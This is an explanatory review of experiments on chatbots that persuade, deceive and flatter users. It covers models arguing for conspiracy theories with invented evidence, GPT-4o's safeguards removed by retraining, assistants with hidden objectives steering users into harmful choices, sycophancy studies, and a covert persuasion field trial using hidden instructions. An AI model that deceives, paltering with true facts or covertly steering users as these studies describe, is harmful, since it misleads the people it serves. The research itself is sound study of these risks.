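The contest with human experts has the longest follow-up. In September 2026, 5 to 10 months after the conversations, the researchers asked participants for their opinions again. Among the 2,782 people who answered, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 (95 per cent interval 0.4 to 3.3), and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation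 after four and a half months.

Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues argue that people who were only telling researchers what they wanted to hear would not still show an effect months later. This is a good argument that the 1.9 points that remained were real persuasion. It is a weaker argument for the other 11 points, which could be persuasion that wore off, answers that were not fully sincere, or both.

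The researchers also considered whether the AI's long messages had overwhelmed people too much for them to think about the content. Opinions formed without much thought tend to fade quickly, but the AI kept at least as large a share of its effect as the humans did. A campaign might sustain the effect by repeating the conversation, but none of these trials tested that. People may also seldom choose to spend 15 minutes discussing policy with a chatbot unpaid.

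## Chatbots that argue for false claims

To find out whether chatbots can deceive people as well as persuade them, researchers need to have chatbots argue for false claims. If a chatbot instead persuades someone to support a policy or a candidate, no one can say for certain that the person has made a mistake.

Many of these false claims are conspiracy theories. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported in *Science* that conversations with a language model durably lowered people's belief in conspiracy theories. According to Wu and colleagues, the chatbot gave each person counterarguments tailored to their own reasons for believing. A follow-up paper, *Just the Facts* (2026), attributes the effect to the facts and evidence in the model's replies.

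If facts are what persuade people, chatbots might be more persuasive when they argue for true claims, which usually have more and better evidence behind them. But a model that can invent evidence can always produce more of it, even for a false claim. The 2024 study could not show whether true claims have an advantage, because its chatbot argued only against conspiracy theories.

### Arguing for and against the same theory

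Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, had AI models argue for and against conspiracy theories. In four experiments, 3,996 Americans each named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and gave reasons for and against it. They then rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be true, and the researchers kept only those who answered between 25 and 75. Common subjects included the assassination of John F. Kennedy, the moon landings and the attacks of 11 September 2001. An AI fact-checker rated 91 per cent of the theories false and 2 per cent true.

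Software then randomly assigned each person to a chatbot that argued for the theory or one that argued against it. The hidden instructions allowed both chatbots to make up evidence, except in the third experiment. Participants typically sent four or five messages and then rated the theory again. The consent form had warned them that information in the study might be inaccurate.

The first three experiments used versions of GPT-4o:

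| Version of GPT-4o | Participants | Belief after promotion | Belief after debunking | False claims when promoting | False claims when debunking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards removed | 1,092 | +13.6 | −12.1 | 26.5% | 11.8% |
| Standard | 814 | +11.9 | −12.9 | 22.8% | 4.5% |
| Standard, told to be accurate | 818 | +4.6 | −11.0 | 5.9% | 4.0% |

When allowed to lie, the chatbot raised belief in the theory by promoting it about as much as it lowered belief by debunking it. Debunking could have been more effective than promotion by at most about 1 point in the first experiment and 3.6 points in the second. OpenAI's safeguards made almost no difference, since the standard model tried to promote the theory in 97 per cent of conversations, the same as the version without safeguards.

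None of the experiments had a control group, so if beliefs tended to drift in one direction between the two ratings, one effect would look too large and the other too small. Costello and colleagues left out a control group because in earlier studies, people who chatted with an AI about an unrelated topic hardly changed their beliefs, so any drift is probably small.

Participants also thought better of the chatbot that misled them. In the first experiment, they rated the strength of its arguments at 4.11 out of 5, compared with 3.84 for the debunking chatbot. They said it gave them more information they had not heard before (6.15 versus 5.14 on a scale from 1 to 10) and found it more collaborative, but no more biased. Trust in generative AI rose in both groups, and by slightly more after promotion. The second experiment gave similar ratings, although the difference in trust was no longer significant.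 (One sentence in the paper reports higher ratings for debunking when all four experiments are combined. This conflicts with the paper's abstract and discussion, and may be a slip.)

The misleading chatbot may have seemed more collaborative because participants had chosen theories they found partly believable, so the debunking chatbot had to tell them they were too credulous. The difference in new information is simpler to explain, because most people already know the official account of the moon landings but haven't seen the invented evidence before.

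### What equal averages leave out

Costello and colleagues conclude that the truth had no consistent advantage in persuading people. Among those who were unsure, a model with permission to lie moved average belief about as far toward a falsehood as away from it. This result doesn't mean that people believe whatever a chatbot tells them, or that falsehoods persuade as well as the truth in every setting.

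The experiments excluded anyone with a firm view. Someone who gives the flat Earth a 2 per cent chance of being true might well dismiss a chatbot's arguments for it. The researchers also measured beliefs within minutes, so nobody knows whether a false belief would last as long as the corrections did in 2024. Most people who ask a chatbot about politics use one that hasn't been instructed to mislead them. In the British trials, Luettgau and colleagues found that conversations with ordinary chatbots made people's political beliefs more accurate.

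The averages also hide a difference between debunking and promotion. In the first experiment, 16 per cent of people moved at least 40 points after debunking, compared with 7 per cent after promotion. Promotion more often persuaded people that the theory might have some truth to it, while debunking persuaded a smaller number to drop it almost entirely. The fourth experiment found the same pattern. Part of the difference may come from the scale, because the average starting point of 55 left 55 points to fall and only 45 to rise, and anyone who started above 60 could not have risen by 40.

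Debunking had a much clearer advantage over promotion in what people were willing to say in public. In the fourth experiment, participants wrote a mock social media post about their theory before and after the conversation and said how likely they would be to share it. After debunking, the share who would post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2. After promotion, the share who would post in support rose by only 8.8 points with Claude Opus 4.6 and 8.5 points with Grok 4, and neither increase was quite statistically significant.

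The researchers suggest that people are more careful about claims that could damage their reputation if they turn out to be false. Participants reported only their intentions and did not post anything. If the result holds in real life, people misled by a chatbot campaign would post its claims less than the change in their private beliefs suggests, and the campaign would be harder to notice.

### Undoing the deception

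Everyone who talked to a promoting chatbot got a correction before leaving. They read that the AI might have used false information, then talked to a new copy of GPT-4o. This copy had the transcript and instructions to rebut each false claim. In the first experiment, belief fell by 19.2 points and ended 5.8 points below where it started. In the second, it fell by 15.4 points and ended 3.2 points below. One participant's confidence that the government sprays chemicals from aircraft to control people's behaviour went from 49 to 99 after the chatbot supplied invented evidence, then to 10 after the correction.

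The correction for conspiracy theories worked much better than the debriefing of people who had used a slanted writing assistant, which did nothing to reverse the shift in their opinions. The correction answered the particular factual claims each person had read. People who have written an essay against the death penalty may have adopted the opinion as their own, and that opinion doesn't depend on any single false claim.

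The conditions for the correction were also close to ideal. It came immediately, from a model that had access to the other model's exact claims, and participants had just learned that they had probably been misled. Some may have lowered their answer to avoid embarrassment. Outside an experiment, a person deceived by a chatbot usually has no reason to seek a correction, and nobody else has a transcript showing which claims to correct.

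### Telling the model to be accurate

In the third experiment, GPT-4o was no longer allowed to invent evidence and was told to use only accurate and truthful arguments. As the table shows, this cut the effect of promotion by more than 60 per cent, while debunking remained about as effective as before.

In 14.8 per cent of the conversations where the model was supposed to promote a theory, it made no real attempt and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out accurate facts. Belief fell by 14.4 points in those conversations, which explains some of the loss. In the others, promotion raised belief by nearly 8 points, or 64 per cent of the standard model's effect. Roughly, then, weaker arguments account for about 4 of the 7 points lost, and the conversations with no real attempt account for about 3. Costello and colleagues emphasize the latter, but their figures suggest that having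 to stick to accurate claims mattered at least as much.

The comparison is not strictly randomized because the researchers recruited the third sample separately. Its members were about 11 years younger on average than those in the first two experiments. Debunking had a steady effect across the samples, so these younger participants are unlikely to have been simply harder to persuade.

### Four newer models

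In the fourth experiment, 1,272 people talked to one of four newer models, which had their developers' normal safeguards and permission to invent evidence. Three of them promoted conspiracy theories readily:

| Model | Belief after promotion | Belief after debunking | Attempted promotion when told to | False claims when promoting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | +23.2 | −17.1 | 97% | 40.7% |
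| Grok 4 | +20.9 | −18.5 | 94% | 82.1% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | +16.1 | −25.3 | 88% | 88.6% |

Most of these effects are much larger than GPT-4o's. The newer models wrote about twice as much per conversation, which fits the evidence from political persuasion that chatbots that say more are more persuasive. Models with higher rates of false claims were not consistently more persuasive. Claude made less than half as many false claims per hundred as Gemini and raised belief more, although the two models differ in many other ways.

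GPT-5.2, by contrast, argued against the theory in 62.5 per cent of the conversations in which it was told to promote it, and declined outright in 15.6 per cent. Belief in the theory fell by an average of 14.0 points, and only 3.6 per cent of the model's claims were false. The paper's abstract describes this as an almost complete refusal, which slightly overstates the result, since GPT-5.2 did try to promote the theory in about one conversation in five. The result still shows that a developer can build a capable model that mostly won't promote such theories. But that doesn't protect anyone from an operator who picks a different model, or who can retrain one, as the researchers did to remove GPT-4o's safeguards for the first experiment.

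Across all four experiments, people who trusted AI more were easier to persuade in either direction, while frequent users of AI were harder to persuade. Political views and age made no reliable difference.

### False explanations for headlines

A deceptive model can persuade people without a conversation. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI*, tested explanations of a sentence or two from GPT-3. They had 1,192 Americans judge 20 news headlines or trivia statements on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true), read feedback from an AI, and revise their answers. Some people saw only a verdict, "This is TRUE" or "This is FALSE", while others also saw a reason. About half of the feedback was wrong, which participants learned only at the end.

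One false headline claimed that Planned Parenthood, an American provider of abortions and other health care, had announced an "Abort-a-Palooza". The deceptive explanation supported the claim by describing a nationwide bus tour that would stop in Raleigh.

A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding an explanation raised belief in false headlines by another 0.32 points (8 points on a 0-to-100 scale) and lowered belief in true ones by another 0.72. Because the explanations misrepresented the facts, they count as manipulation under the DeepMind group's definition. But most of the effect came from the verdict, which gave no reasons, so people were largely deferring to something that looked like a fact-checking tool.

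The claim in the paper's title is less secure. People revised their answers more after deceptive explanations than after honest ones, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 points for false ones. But someone who already thinks a true headline is probably true can't move much further when an honest explanation agrees, while a deceptive one can move them across most of the scale. The gap may reflect how much room people had to change their answers rather than how convincing the explanations were. The researchers also had not planned this comparison in advance.

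Explanations that didn't logically support the verdict were less effective at making people believe false headlines. People who scored well on a test of reflective thinking were not detectably less likely to be misled. People who rated themselves as knowledgeable about a false headline were somewhat more likely to believe it after a deceptive explanation.

The results for trivia statements need more caution. One printed example marks "The black box in a plane is black" as true and the correct explanation, that the box is bright orange, as deceptive. The headline results don't depend on this item, but the error raises some doubt about how carefully the researchers checked their materials.

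### Assistants with a hidden objective

Both of those studies measured beliefs, while *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) looked at choices that would hurt the person making them. The 233 participants each got three imaginary problems, either about shopping, such as choosing a fitness tracker, or about emotional difficulties, such as a conflict with a close friend. Each problem had one good option and three harmful ones. For the tracker, the harmful options were a product that probably didn't exist, one that cost more than the budget allowed, and a cheap one with an expensive subscription.

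Participants rated the options, exchanged at least ten turns with an assistant based on GPT-4o, and rated the options again. One version of the assistant tried to help. A second had a secret goal of steering participants toward a particular harmful option, and a third had the same goal and a list of manipulation techniques from the psychological literature.

| Decisions that changed | Neutral assistant | Hidden objective | Hidden objective and techniques |
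|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping: to a harmful option | 28.3% | 61.4% | 59.6% |
| Shopping: to the best option | 31.7% | 5.3% | 4.4% |
| Emotional: to a harmful option | 12.8% | 42.3% | 41.5% |
| Emotional: to the best option | 28.2% | 11.7% | 13.0% |

(The abstract gives slightly different figures for two of the shopping groups, 35.8 per cent for the neutral assistant and 62.3 per cent for the hidden objective.)

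Between 76 and 87 per cent of people found the manipulative assistants helpful, compared with 87 to 98 per cent for the neutral one. In the shopping task, 13 per cent of people whose assistant had only the hidden objective mentioned signs of an ulterior motive without being asked. This rose to 29 per cent when the assistant also had the list of techniques, so the techniques may have made the motive easier to notice.

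Sabour and colleagues conclude that a hidden objective is enough to sway people and that psychological tactics add little, but their data support only a weaker claim. Even the assistant without the list of tactics had the participant's personality traits and instructions to consider the weaknesses that came with them, so it had more than a hidden objective. Each group also had only about 40 people, too few to rule out a moderate benefit from the tactics.

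Of these experiments, this one comes closest to what most people mean by manipulation, because the assistant posed as a helper while working against the user. But the experiment can't show how much of the effect came from manipulative methods, because no assistant openly recommended the harmful option using honest arguments. The products were also imaginary and cost participants nothing, whereas a person spending their own money might look for reviews of a tracker that is only available to pre-order.

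### A developer's own tests

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) reports nine Google DeepMind studies that tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the United States, Britain and India, covering public policy, finance and health. The studies tried to measure harmful methods separately from harmful outcomes, a distinction taken from the definition of manipulation by El-Sayed and colleagues, which some of the same researchers had worked on.

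The model always had a hidden goal of winning the participant over to one side. In one condition, the researchers instructed it to use specific manipulative tactics. In another, they did not mention such tactics and forbade it to deceive or invent misinformation. A control group read information cards instead. The researchers counted how often the model used manipulative tactics, which they call its propensity. They also measured changes in belief on a scale from 0 to 100, then asked people to commit to an action in principle and to commit money.

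Gemini used manipulative tactics when instructed to, and it changed people's beliefs and behaviour. The results differed between topics and countries, so a test on British voters may be a poor guide to the effects of health advice in India. How often the model used manipulative tactics did not consistently predict how much people changed, so a company that only counts these tactics in transcripts could misjudge its model's influence.

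The researchers call their outcome "persuasive efficacy" rather than manipulative efficacy because a good argument in the same conversation may have changed a person's mind. The effects are also harder to compare with those in political trials because the control group read cards that were one-sided too. The tests therefore measure what a chatbot adds to slanted reading material, while a comparison with unrelated text would also include the effect of the slant.

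### Misleading people with true statements

Most of what GPT-4o said to promote a theory was accurate, even when it was allowed to lie. Costello and colleagues looked separately at the quarter of conversations with the highest accuracy scores in each of the first three experiments. In these conversations, promotion still raised belief by 10.7, 11.5 and 5.1 points, close to the averages for all conversations. The researchers did not assign accuracy at random, so these conversations may have differed in other ways, but false claims were clearly not essential to raising belief.

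Misleading someone with true statements is called paltering. Suppose a person is unsure whether aircraft secretly spray chemicals, and a chatbot tells them that governments have paid pilots to release chemicals into clouds to make rain, and that armed forces keep many of their flights secret. Both statements are true. But if the chatbot leaves out that the white trails behind airliners are mostly ice formed from the water in their exhaust, the person may well wrongly conclude that the secret spraying is real.

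A rule that every claim must be accurate would not catch this, but it has some value, since the accuracy instruction removed most of the effect of promotion. Dealing with the rest would take a broader rule that the evidence as a whole must support the conclusion. GPT-5.2's behaviour suggests that a model can apply something like this broader rule, at least to well-known conspiracy theories.

The accuracy instruction worked as well as it did because nearly all the theories were false, so there were few honest arguments for them. On a contested question such as the city's traffic charge, a chatbot arguing for either side has plenty of accurate facts to choose from, so an accuracy rule would probably leave it almost as persuasive as before. The broader standard would also help less, because informed people disagree about which conclusion the evidence supports. A regulator could still check whether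 the chatbot mentioned the other side and whether it told the user that it had been set up to argue for one side.

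## Chatbots that agree with the user

A chatbot that agrees with the user can produce one-sided text even without a hidden goal. It gives a supporter of the city's traffic charge reasons to support the charge and an opponent reasons to oppose it. Neither changes sides and their average opinion stays the same, but both may become more certain.

*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* defines a model as sycophantic if its outputs affirm what users believe "regardless of correctness". This definition is narrower than the usual sense of insincere flattery, because insincerity is hard to establish for a program. The researchers added a wrong belief to a question ("I think the answer is X") and checked how often the model's answer changed from right to wrong. This test requires a correct answer, so on contested questions researchers have to check instead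 whether a model gives different arguments to people on opposite sides.

Training is one cause of sycophancy. Companies adjust their models using people's ratings of replies, and these ratings can favour answers that match the rater's beliefs over true ones (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2024, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*).

Chatbots' sycophancy also depends on how users phrase a message. UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, found almost no sycophancy when users asked a question. When they put the same claim as a statement, scores on its sycophancy scale were 24 percentage points higher. Sycophancy was higher for statements beginning "I believe" than for plain statements, and highest for those beginning "I am convinced", so people who are already sure tend to get the most agreement.

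*AI Pandering* (2026) found that ChatGPT and Grok adjusted to users' political ideology even though the users never stated it. The users were language models posing as people with different political views, and they discussed immigration, election integrity and vaccine safety with the chatbots. Researchers at Penn State similarly found that a model mirrored users' political views more when it could infer them accurately from the conversation.

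### Three experiments on political opinions

*Sycophantic AI increases attitude extremity and overconfidence* (Rathje, Ye and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments, with 3,285 participants, on how chatbots that agree with users affect their opinions. *Sycophantic chatbots inflate people’s perceptions that they are “better than average”* (Hedrih, 2026) describes how the experiments were designed.

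In the first experiment, 1,083 Americans had a short conversation with GPT-4o. One group discussed gun control with a chatbot instructed to validate their perspective. A second group's chatbot was instructed to question their beliefs and open them up to other views, and a third group used GPT-4o without added instructions. The control group talked about owning cats and dogs. Everyone rated their agreement with gun control and their certainty before and after the conversation.

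The second experiment repeated this with 1,019 people. It used GPT-5 and covered three other topics: abortion, immigration and universal healthcare. The third had 1,183 participants and used GPT-5, Claude and Gemini.

The agreeing chatbot made people's opinions more extreme (further from the middle of the scale) by 2.68 percentage points and made people more certain of them by 4.04 points, according to Iyer (2025) in *What Research Says About 'AI Sycophancy'*. The disagreeing chatbot reduced extremity by 2.28 points compared with the control group, and also reduced certainty.

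These changes are small compared with the 9.4-point shift that persuasive chatbots produced in the British trials, partly because someone who already supports gun control at 90 out of 100 has little room to become more extreme. The chatbot increased certainty more than extremity, which would make sense if it mostly gave people better reasons for opinions they already held.

GPT-4o without added instructions did not make opinions significantly more extreme, although the researchers had predicted it would. The main results are therefore about chatbots explicitly told to agree or disagree. An ordinary chatbot may have a smaller effect, or none that an experiment of this size could detect.

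People who had talked to an agreeing chatbot also rated themselves higher relative to the average person on traits such as intelligence and empathy. This overconfidence differs from feeling well informed about gun control, and suggests that praise for someone's reasoning can affect how they see themselves in general.

Participants enjoyed the agreeing chatbots more and preferred them when they had a choice. They saw the agreeing chatbots as unbiased and the disagreeing ones as highly biased, though both had instructions to take a side. Similarly, people in the writing-assistant experiments were less likely to object to slanted suggestions that matched their own view. This is a problem for any safeguard that relies on users noticing a slant, because users have little reason to suspect a one-sided answer they agree with.

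### Facts or flattery

An agreeable chatbot supplies facts for the user's side and tells the user that they are right. The third experiment separated these two behaviors by having some of the agreeing and disagreeing chatbots provide facts about the topic, while others only validated or disagreed with the user.

When the chatbots provided facts, people who talked to one that agreed with them ended up with more extreme opinions than people who talked to one that disagreed. Without facts, there was no significant difference. How much people enjoyed the conversation depended mainly on whether the chatbot validated them. Rathje and colleagues conclude that the one-sided selection of facts made people more extreme and more certain, and that the flattery made the conversation pleasant.

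The comparison between agreeing and disagreeing chatbots doesn't show how much of the effect came from facts that supported the user, because the gap could arise from one raising extremity, the other lowering it, or both. Still, the result matches the trials of persuasive chatbots, where the number of factual claims was the best predictor of how far people's opinions moved. If facts have the same role here, a chatbot that stopped complimenting its users but kept choosing facts that supported their views would be less enjoyable and about as likely to entrench their opinions.

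Leaving out the other side may matter in private disputes too. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) examines conversations about personal conflicts. Iyer reports that the 11 models in the study affirmed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than humans did. Participants who used a sycophantic model were more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. The researchers attribute this to the sycophantic replies being less likely to mention the other person's perspective. However, the experiments compared sycophantic AI with non-sycophantic AI, so they don't show what would have happened if participants had thought about the conflict on their own.

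### How a fair-minded person can be misled

Batista and Griffiths (2026) show in *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* that a chatbot that agrees with users can make them more certain even if they aren't biased toward what they want to hear. In their mathematical model, the user is a Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. The user's only mistake is to assume that the chatbot's examples are a fair sample.

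A Bayesian revises the odds on a hypothesis by multiplying:

new odds = old odds × (probability of the example if the hypothesis is true ÷ its probability if the hypothesis is false)

Suppose a woman suspects that traffic charges hurt small shops, and puts the odds at 1 to 1. She tells a chatbot what she suspects and asks about other cities. It describes three where shops lost trade after a charge began. She assumes they are typical, and thinks each example is twice as likely if charges hurt shops as if they don't. Her new odds are 8 to 1 (1 × 2 × 2 × 2), so she is now 8/9, or 89 per cent, sure.

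If the chatbot picked those cities because they fitted her suspicion, it would have found three like them whether or not charges usually hurt shops. In that case each example was equally likely either way, so she should have multiplied her odds by 1 each time and stayed at even odds. Her neighbour, who suspects that charges help shops, might get three cities where trade improved and become 89 per cent sure of the opposite, even if all six examples were true.

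Batista and Griffiths work this out more generally. An unbiased chatbot draws its examples from the world as it is, so a Bayesian who keeps asking will eventually settle on the truth, provided it is among the hypotheses being considered. A sycophantic chatbot draws its examples from the world as it would be if the user were right. Write *d*₀ for the evidence people start with, *d*₁ for the chatbot's example and *h* for a hypothesis. If people choose which hypothesis to put to the chatbot in proportion to how probable the starting evidence makes it, then:

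average of *p*(*h* | *d*₀, *d*₁) = *p*(*h* | *d*₀)

The chatbot's example doesn't change the average belief across many users, because some move toward one hypothesis and some toward another, and these movements cancel out. But each user who keeps asking about the same hypothesis becomes steadily more certain of it, even though the group as a whole has learned nothing.

In *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) use modelling and simulation to study a more extreme outcome, in which people become dangerously confident of outlandish beliefs after long conversations. They similarly conclude that perfect reasoning is not enough to protect a user.

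### A number game

Batista and Griffiths tested their account with a modified version of the psychologist Peter Wason's 1960 puzzle. The 557 participants saw the numbers 2-4-6 and had to work out the rule behind them. In each of three rounds they proposed a rule and rated from 0 to 100 how likely it was to be correct. Between rounds, a chatbot running on GPT-5.1 showed them another sequence that followed the rule.

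The rule was that all three numbers were even, but many people think of a narrower one, such as numbers that go up by two. A sequence like 8-10-12 fits both rules, so it seems to confirm the narrower one but doesn't show which is correct. The sequence 2-8-14 fits only the actual rule, so it rules out the narrower one.

The researchers varied how the chatbot chose its sequences:

| Chatbot | Found the rule | Change in confidence (points) |
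|---|---|---|
| Told to confirm the person's rule | 8.4% | +9.5 |
| Ordinary GPT-5.1 | 5.9% | +5.4 |
| Told to contradict the person's rule | 14.1% | −20.6 |
| Showed random even numbers | 29.5% | −56.8 |

A fifth group used a chatbot whose instructions were to validate their thinking enthusiastically but did not specify which numbers to show. In this group, 11.8 per cent found the rule.

The ordinary model had no instruction to agree with users, but its users became 5.4 points more confident, and only about one in 17 found the rule. People who saw random sequences found it five times as often. They also lost most of their confidence, which was reasonable, since about seven in ten of them still had the wrong answer.

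The evidence that confirming examples prevented people from finding the rule is less clear. The rates at which people found it with the confirming and contradicting chatbots differed by 5.7 percentage points, which could be due to chance. The chatbots' effects on confidence clearly differed, even among people who never found the rule. Their confidence rose by 10.5 points with the confirming chatbot and fell by 15.8 with the contradicting one. About 16 per cent of the random-sequence group dropped out before giving a final confidence rating, compared with 2 per cent of the confirming chatbot's group, so some of the largest gap in the table may be due to differences in who stayed.

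It is also uncertain why the ordinary model behaved as it did. Batista and Griffiths suggest that it may have favored answers that please the user, continued the pattern the user had just described, as language models learn to do, or treated the stated rule as a request to verify it. The result for the user is the same, but a company would need to know which explanation was right to fix the problem.

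The task was not political, and people have little stake in whether a rule is about even numbers. Batista and Griffiths think the effect on political beliefs could be weaker, because people hold them more firmly, or stronger, because companies train their models to avoid causing offence. In the gun control experiment, GPT-4o did not significantly affect how extreme people's views were. This suggests a weaker effect, although GPT-4o was an older model and extremity is not the same as confidence.

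### Agreeing, opposing and balanced chatbots

If agreement entrenches opinions, a chatbot that disagrees or gives both sides might help. In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) compared these approaches with agreement in a small experiment. The 83 participants prepared for an online discussion by talking to a chatbot that always supported their arguments, always opposed them, or took neither side. They then discussed the same issue with another person.

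People who had used the opposing chatbot were significantly more likely to change their opinion than those who had used either of the other two, including the one that presented both sides. The groups were small, so the size of the difference is uncertain. The later discussion with another person could also have changed some opinions, regardless of which chatbot people had used.

This comparison doesn't show whether people who kept their opinion became more certain of it. The agreeing chatbot did lead its users to later use more agreeable language with their human partners.

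People trusted the chatbot less when it opposed their views. Opposition may also fail with people who hold extreme views, the group it is most meant to reach. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios*, which had 336 participants, the conversations suggested that people with moderate views were more open to a chatbot's arguments, while some with extreme views became more entrenched when it disagreed with them. The researchers call these findings exploratory.

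A respectful tone can make disagreement less obvious. In *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization* (2026), participants talked to chatbots that agreed or disagreed with them while posing as members of their own political camp or the other one. Most participants correctly identified which kind they had, but they were less accurate when the chatbot disagreed, especially if it posed as one of their own. The researchers suggest that the chatbot's respectful manner hid the disagreement. A chatbot that disagrees politely might therefore seem less biased than the disagreeing chatbots did to Rathje's participants.

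Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, tested a milder alternative to constant opposition. They had 200 people discuss three proposals with GPT-5.4-mini: stronger content moderation on social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. They told one version of the model to put accuracy above agreement, another to be supportive with gentle criticism, and a third to agree even at the expense of the facts. A fourth version had no added instructions.

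On a standard test of how often a model sides with users' stated opinions, the ordinary version agreed 71.7 per cent of the time, the accuracy-first version 54.8 per cent and the most agreeable version 89.5 per cent. These large differences did not significantly affect how often participants changed their opinion. Participants who talked to the accuracy-first version were more likely to lose confidence in their opinion than those who talked to the ordinary one.

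That result resembles the drop in certainty with the disagreeing chatbots in Rathje's experiments. It doesn't show that the ordinary model raised anyone's confidence, because every participant discussed the proposals with some version of the chatbot. Each version had only about 50 users, so the experiment could have missed modest effects on opinion.

Participants found the accuracy-first version less respectful and less satisfying than the other three, but the two sycophantic versions scored no better than the ordinary one. A company that trains its model on user ratings would therefore have a reason to keep the model as agreeable as it is, but not necessarily to make it more agreeable.

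### When agreeable advice brings people together

The best evidence against the worry comes from Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*. They gave 1,500 people ten decision problems each, from a set of 30 that economists had used in earlier research, such as how to invest money, how much to give a stranger, what the stock market will do, and whether to support a public policy. Participants read each problem, said which way they were leaning, and then either decided alone or talked to a chatbot first. The chatbot was either ordinary or instructed to be more sycophantic.

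The ordinary chatbot was clearly sycophantic, giving 63 per cent more arguments for the direction a person was leaning than against it. Yet compared with deciding alone, using it brought the choices of people who started on opposite sides closer together by 0.22 SD. Those choices should have ended up further apart if such advice pushes people further the way they already lean. There was at least weak statistical evidence of convergence in 10 of the 30 tasks, and of divergence in one.

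Few researchers had expected this. Conlon and Schwardmann asked 249 experts from the social and computer sciences to predict the result, and 82.3 per cent thought the chatbot would make choices diverge.

The version with extra instructions to agree brought people's views together less than the ordinary one did, but it did not leave them detectably further apart than those of people who had decided alone.

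The simplest explanation is that a biased adviser can still provide useful information. A chatbot that lists five points for a person's view and three against it still gives them three objections, some of which may be new to them. Choices converged more when the chatbot made a larger share of opposing arguments or stated more facts. On questions with a correct answer, the ordinary chatbot also improved accuracy by 0.12 standard deviations. The woman asking about small shops had a worse adviser because her chatbot mentioned no city where trade had improved.

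Users may also allow for the bias. A user who knows that the chatbot usually finds five points in her favour and three against, whatever she believes, learns nothing about which side has the better case from seeing that split again. Bayesian users who expect this sycophancy would not become falsely certain. They would go wrong only if the chatbot was more sycophantic than they expected, which could explain why the extra instructions weakened convergence. The main difference between the two accounts is that Batista and Griffiths assume users don't know about the bias, while Conlon and Schwardmann assume that on average they do.

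There is only indirect evidence that people make this correction. People who used AI at least weekly converged more, as one would expect if experience teaches them to discount agreement, but frequent users may differ from others in other ways too. The University of Florida's *How does AI sycophancy affect user trust?* describes an experiment about self-driving cars in which people could often tell that a chatbot was trying too hard to please them when it both adopted their opinion and complimented them. According to Conlon and Schwardmann, agreement without flattery increased trust in that experiment, so people may not discount agreement when the tone is neutral.

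Although their views converged and became less extreme, participants who had talked to the ordinary chatbot were more confident that they had made the best decision for themselves, both on questions with a correct answer and on matters of preference. Some of this confidence was justified because their answers to factual problems had improved, but nobody can say whether it was justified on matters of preference.

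The results may differ for politics because people already know more about it. Someone deciding how much to contribute to a shared fund in an economics experiment has probably never considered the problem, so they can learn a lot even from a slanted answer. Most Americans have heard the main arguments about gun control many times and may learn little new from a chatbot that briefly mentions the other side. The 30 problems included support for public policies, but the study was designed to measure effects across many kinds of decisions, so it doesn't settle what happens with political ones.

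Conlon and Schwardmann also looked for signs that chatbots outside the laboratory would do more damage. They sent 60 standard opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies. On average, these models were about as sycophantic as the ordinary chatbot in their experiment, with no upward trend over time. Participants in the experiment found the more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable, and were slightly less keen to use it again. This is consistent with Rathje's experiments, where people preferred chatbots that agreed with them to chatbots that challenged them. Most people seem to like about the amount of agreement that chatbots already give them.

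These tests used single opening messages from users the models knew nothing about. But many chatbots can draw on earlier conversations, and the Penn State study found that models mirrored users' political views more when they could infer them. A chatbot that has talked to someone for months could therefore be more sycophantic than it would be in these tests, and the change may be too gradual for the person to notice.

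## An eight-week field experiment on covert persuasion

In May 2025 Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about unrelated subjects such as baseball and sinus treatments. A company that wanted to change its users' opinions could do so less obviously, by giving some arguments slightly more weight than others.

Yamil Velez, Julian Nikolovski and Joshua Kalla tested covert persuasion in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. Almost all the evidence on persuasive chatbots comes from surveys that pay people to discuss a chosen topic. These surveys measure how much a persuasive conversation changes opinions, but not how often one would happen in daily life, so they could overstate the danger. They could also understate it, because participants talk once to an unfamiliar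 chatbot, while an assistant people use every day could return to a subject for weeks.

### A new assistant for 3,160 voters

In the summer of 2026 the researchers emailed 4.97 million registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota an invitation to try a new AI assistant. The assistant could search the web, create images and hold spoken conversations, and it ran on DeepSeek V3.2 or, if the user preferred, Claude Sonnet 5. The 4,423 people who enrolled spent about four weeks getting used to it, with paid tasks such as planning trips and checking political claims. Their average trust in it rose from 3.27 to 3.42 on a five-point scale.

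The researchers then randomly divided 3,160 active users into three groups for the next eight weeks:

- For 1,422 people, the assistant had a hidden instruction to argue against their existing view of universal basic income (UBI).
- Another 1,106 kept the unmodified assistant.
- The other 632 also kept the unmodified assistant, but had one overtly persuasive conversation about UBI during the final survey.

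The hidden instruction described the model as a proponent or opponent of UBI. When a conversation touched on jobs, money, taxes, automation or poverty, the model was to explain what UBI is and add one or two sentences for or against it, "as a natural continuation, not a lecture". It was to do this at most once per conversation, and not at all if no opening arose.

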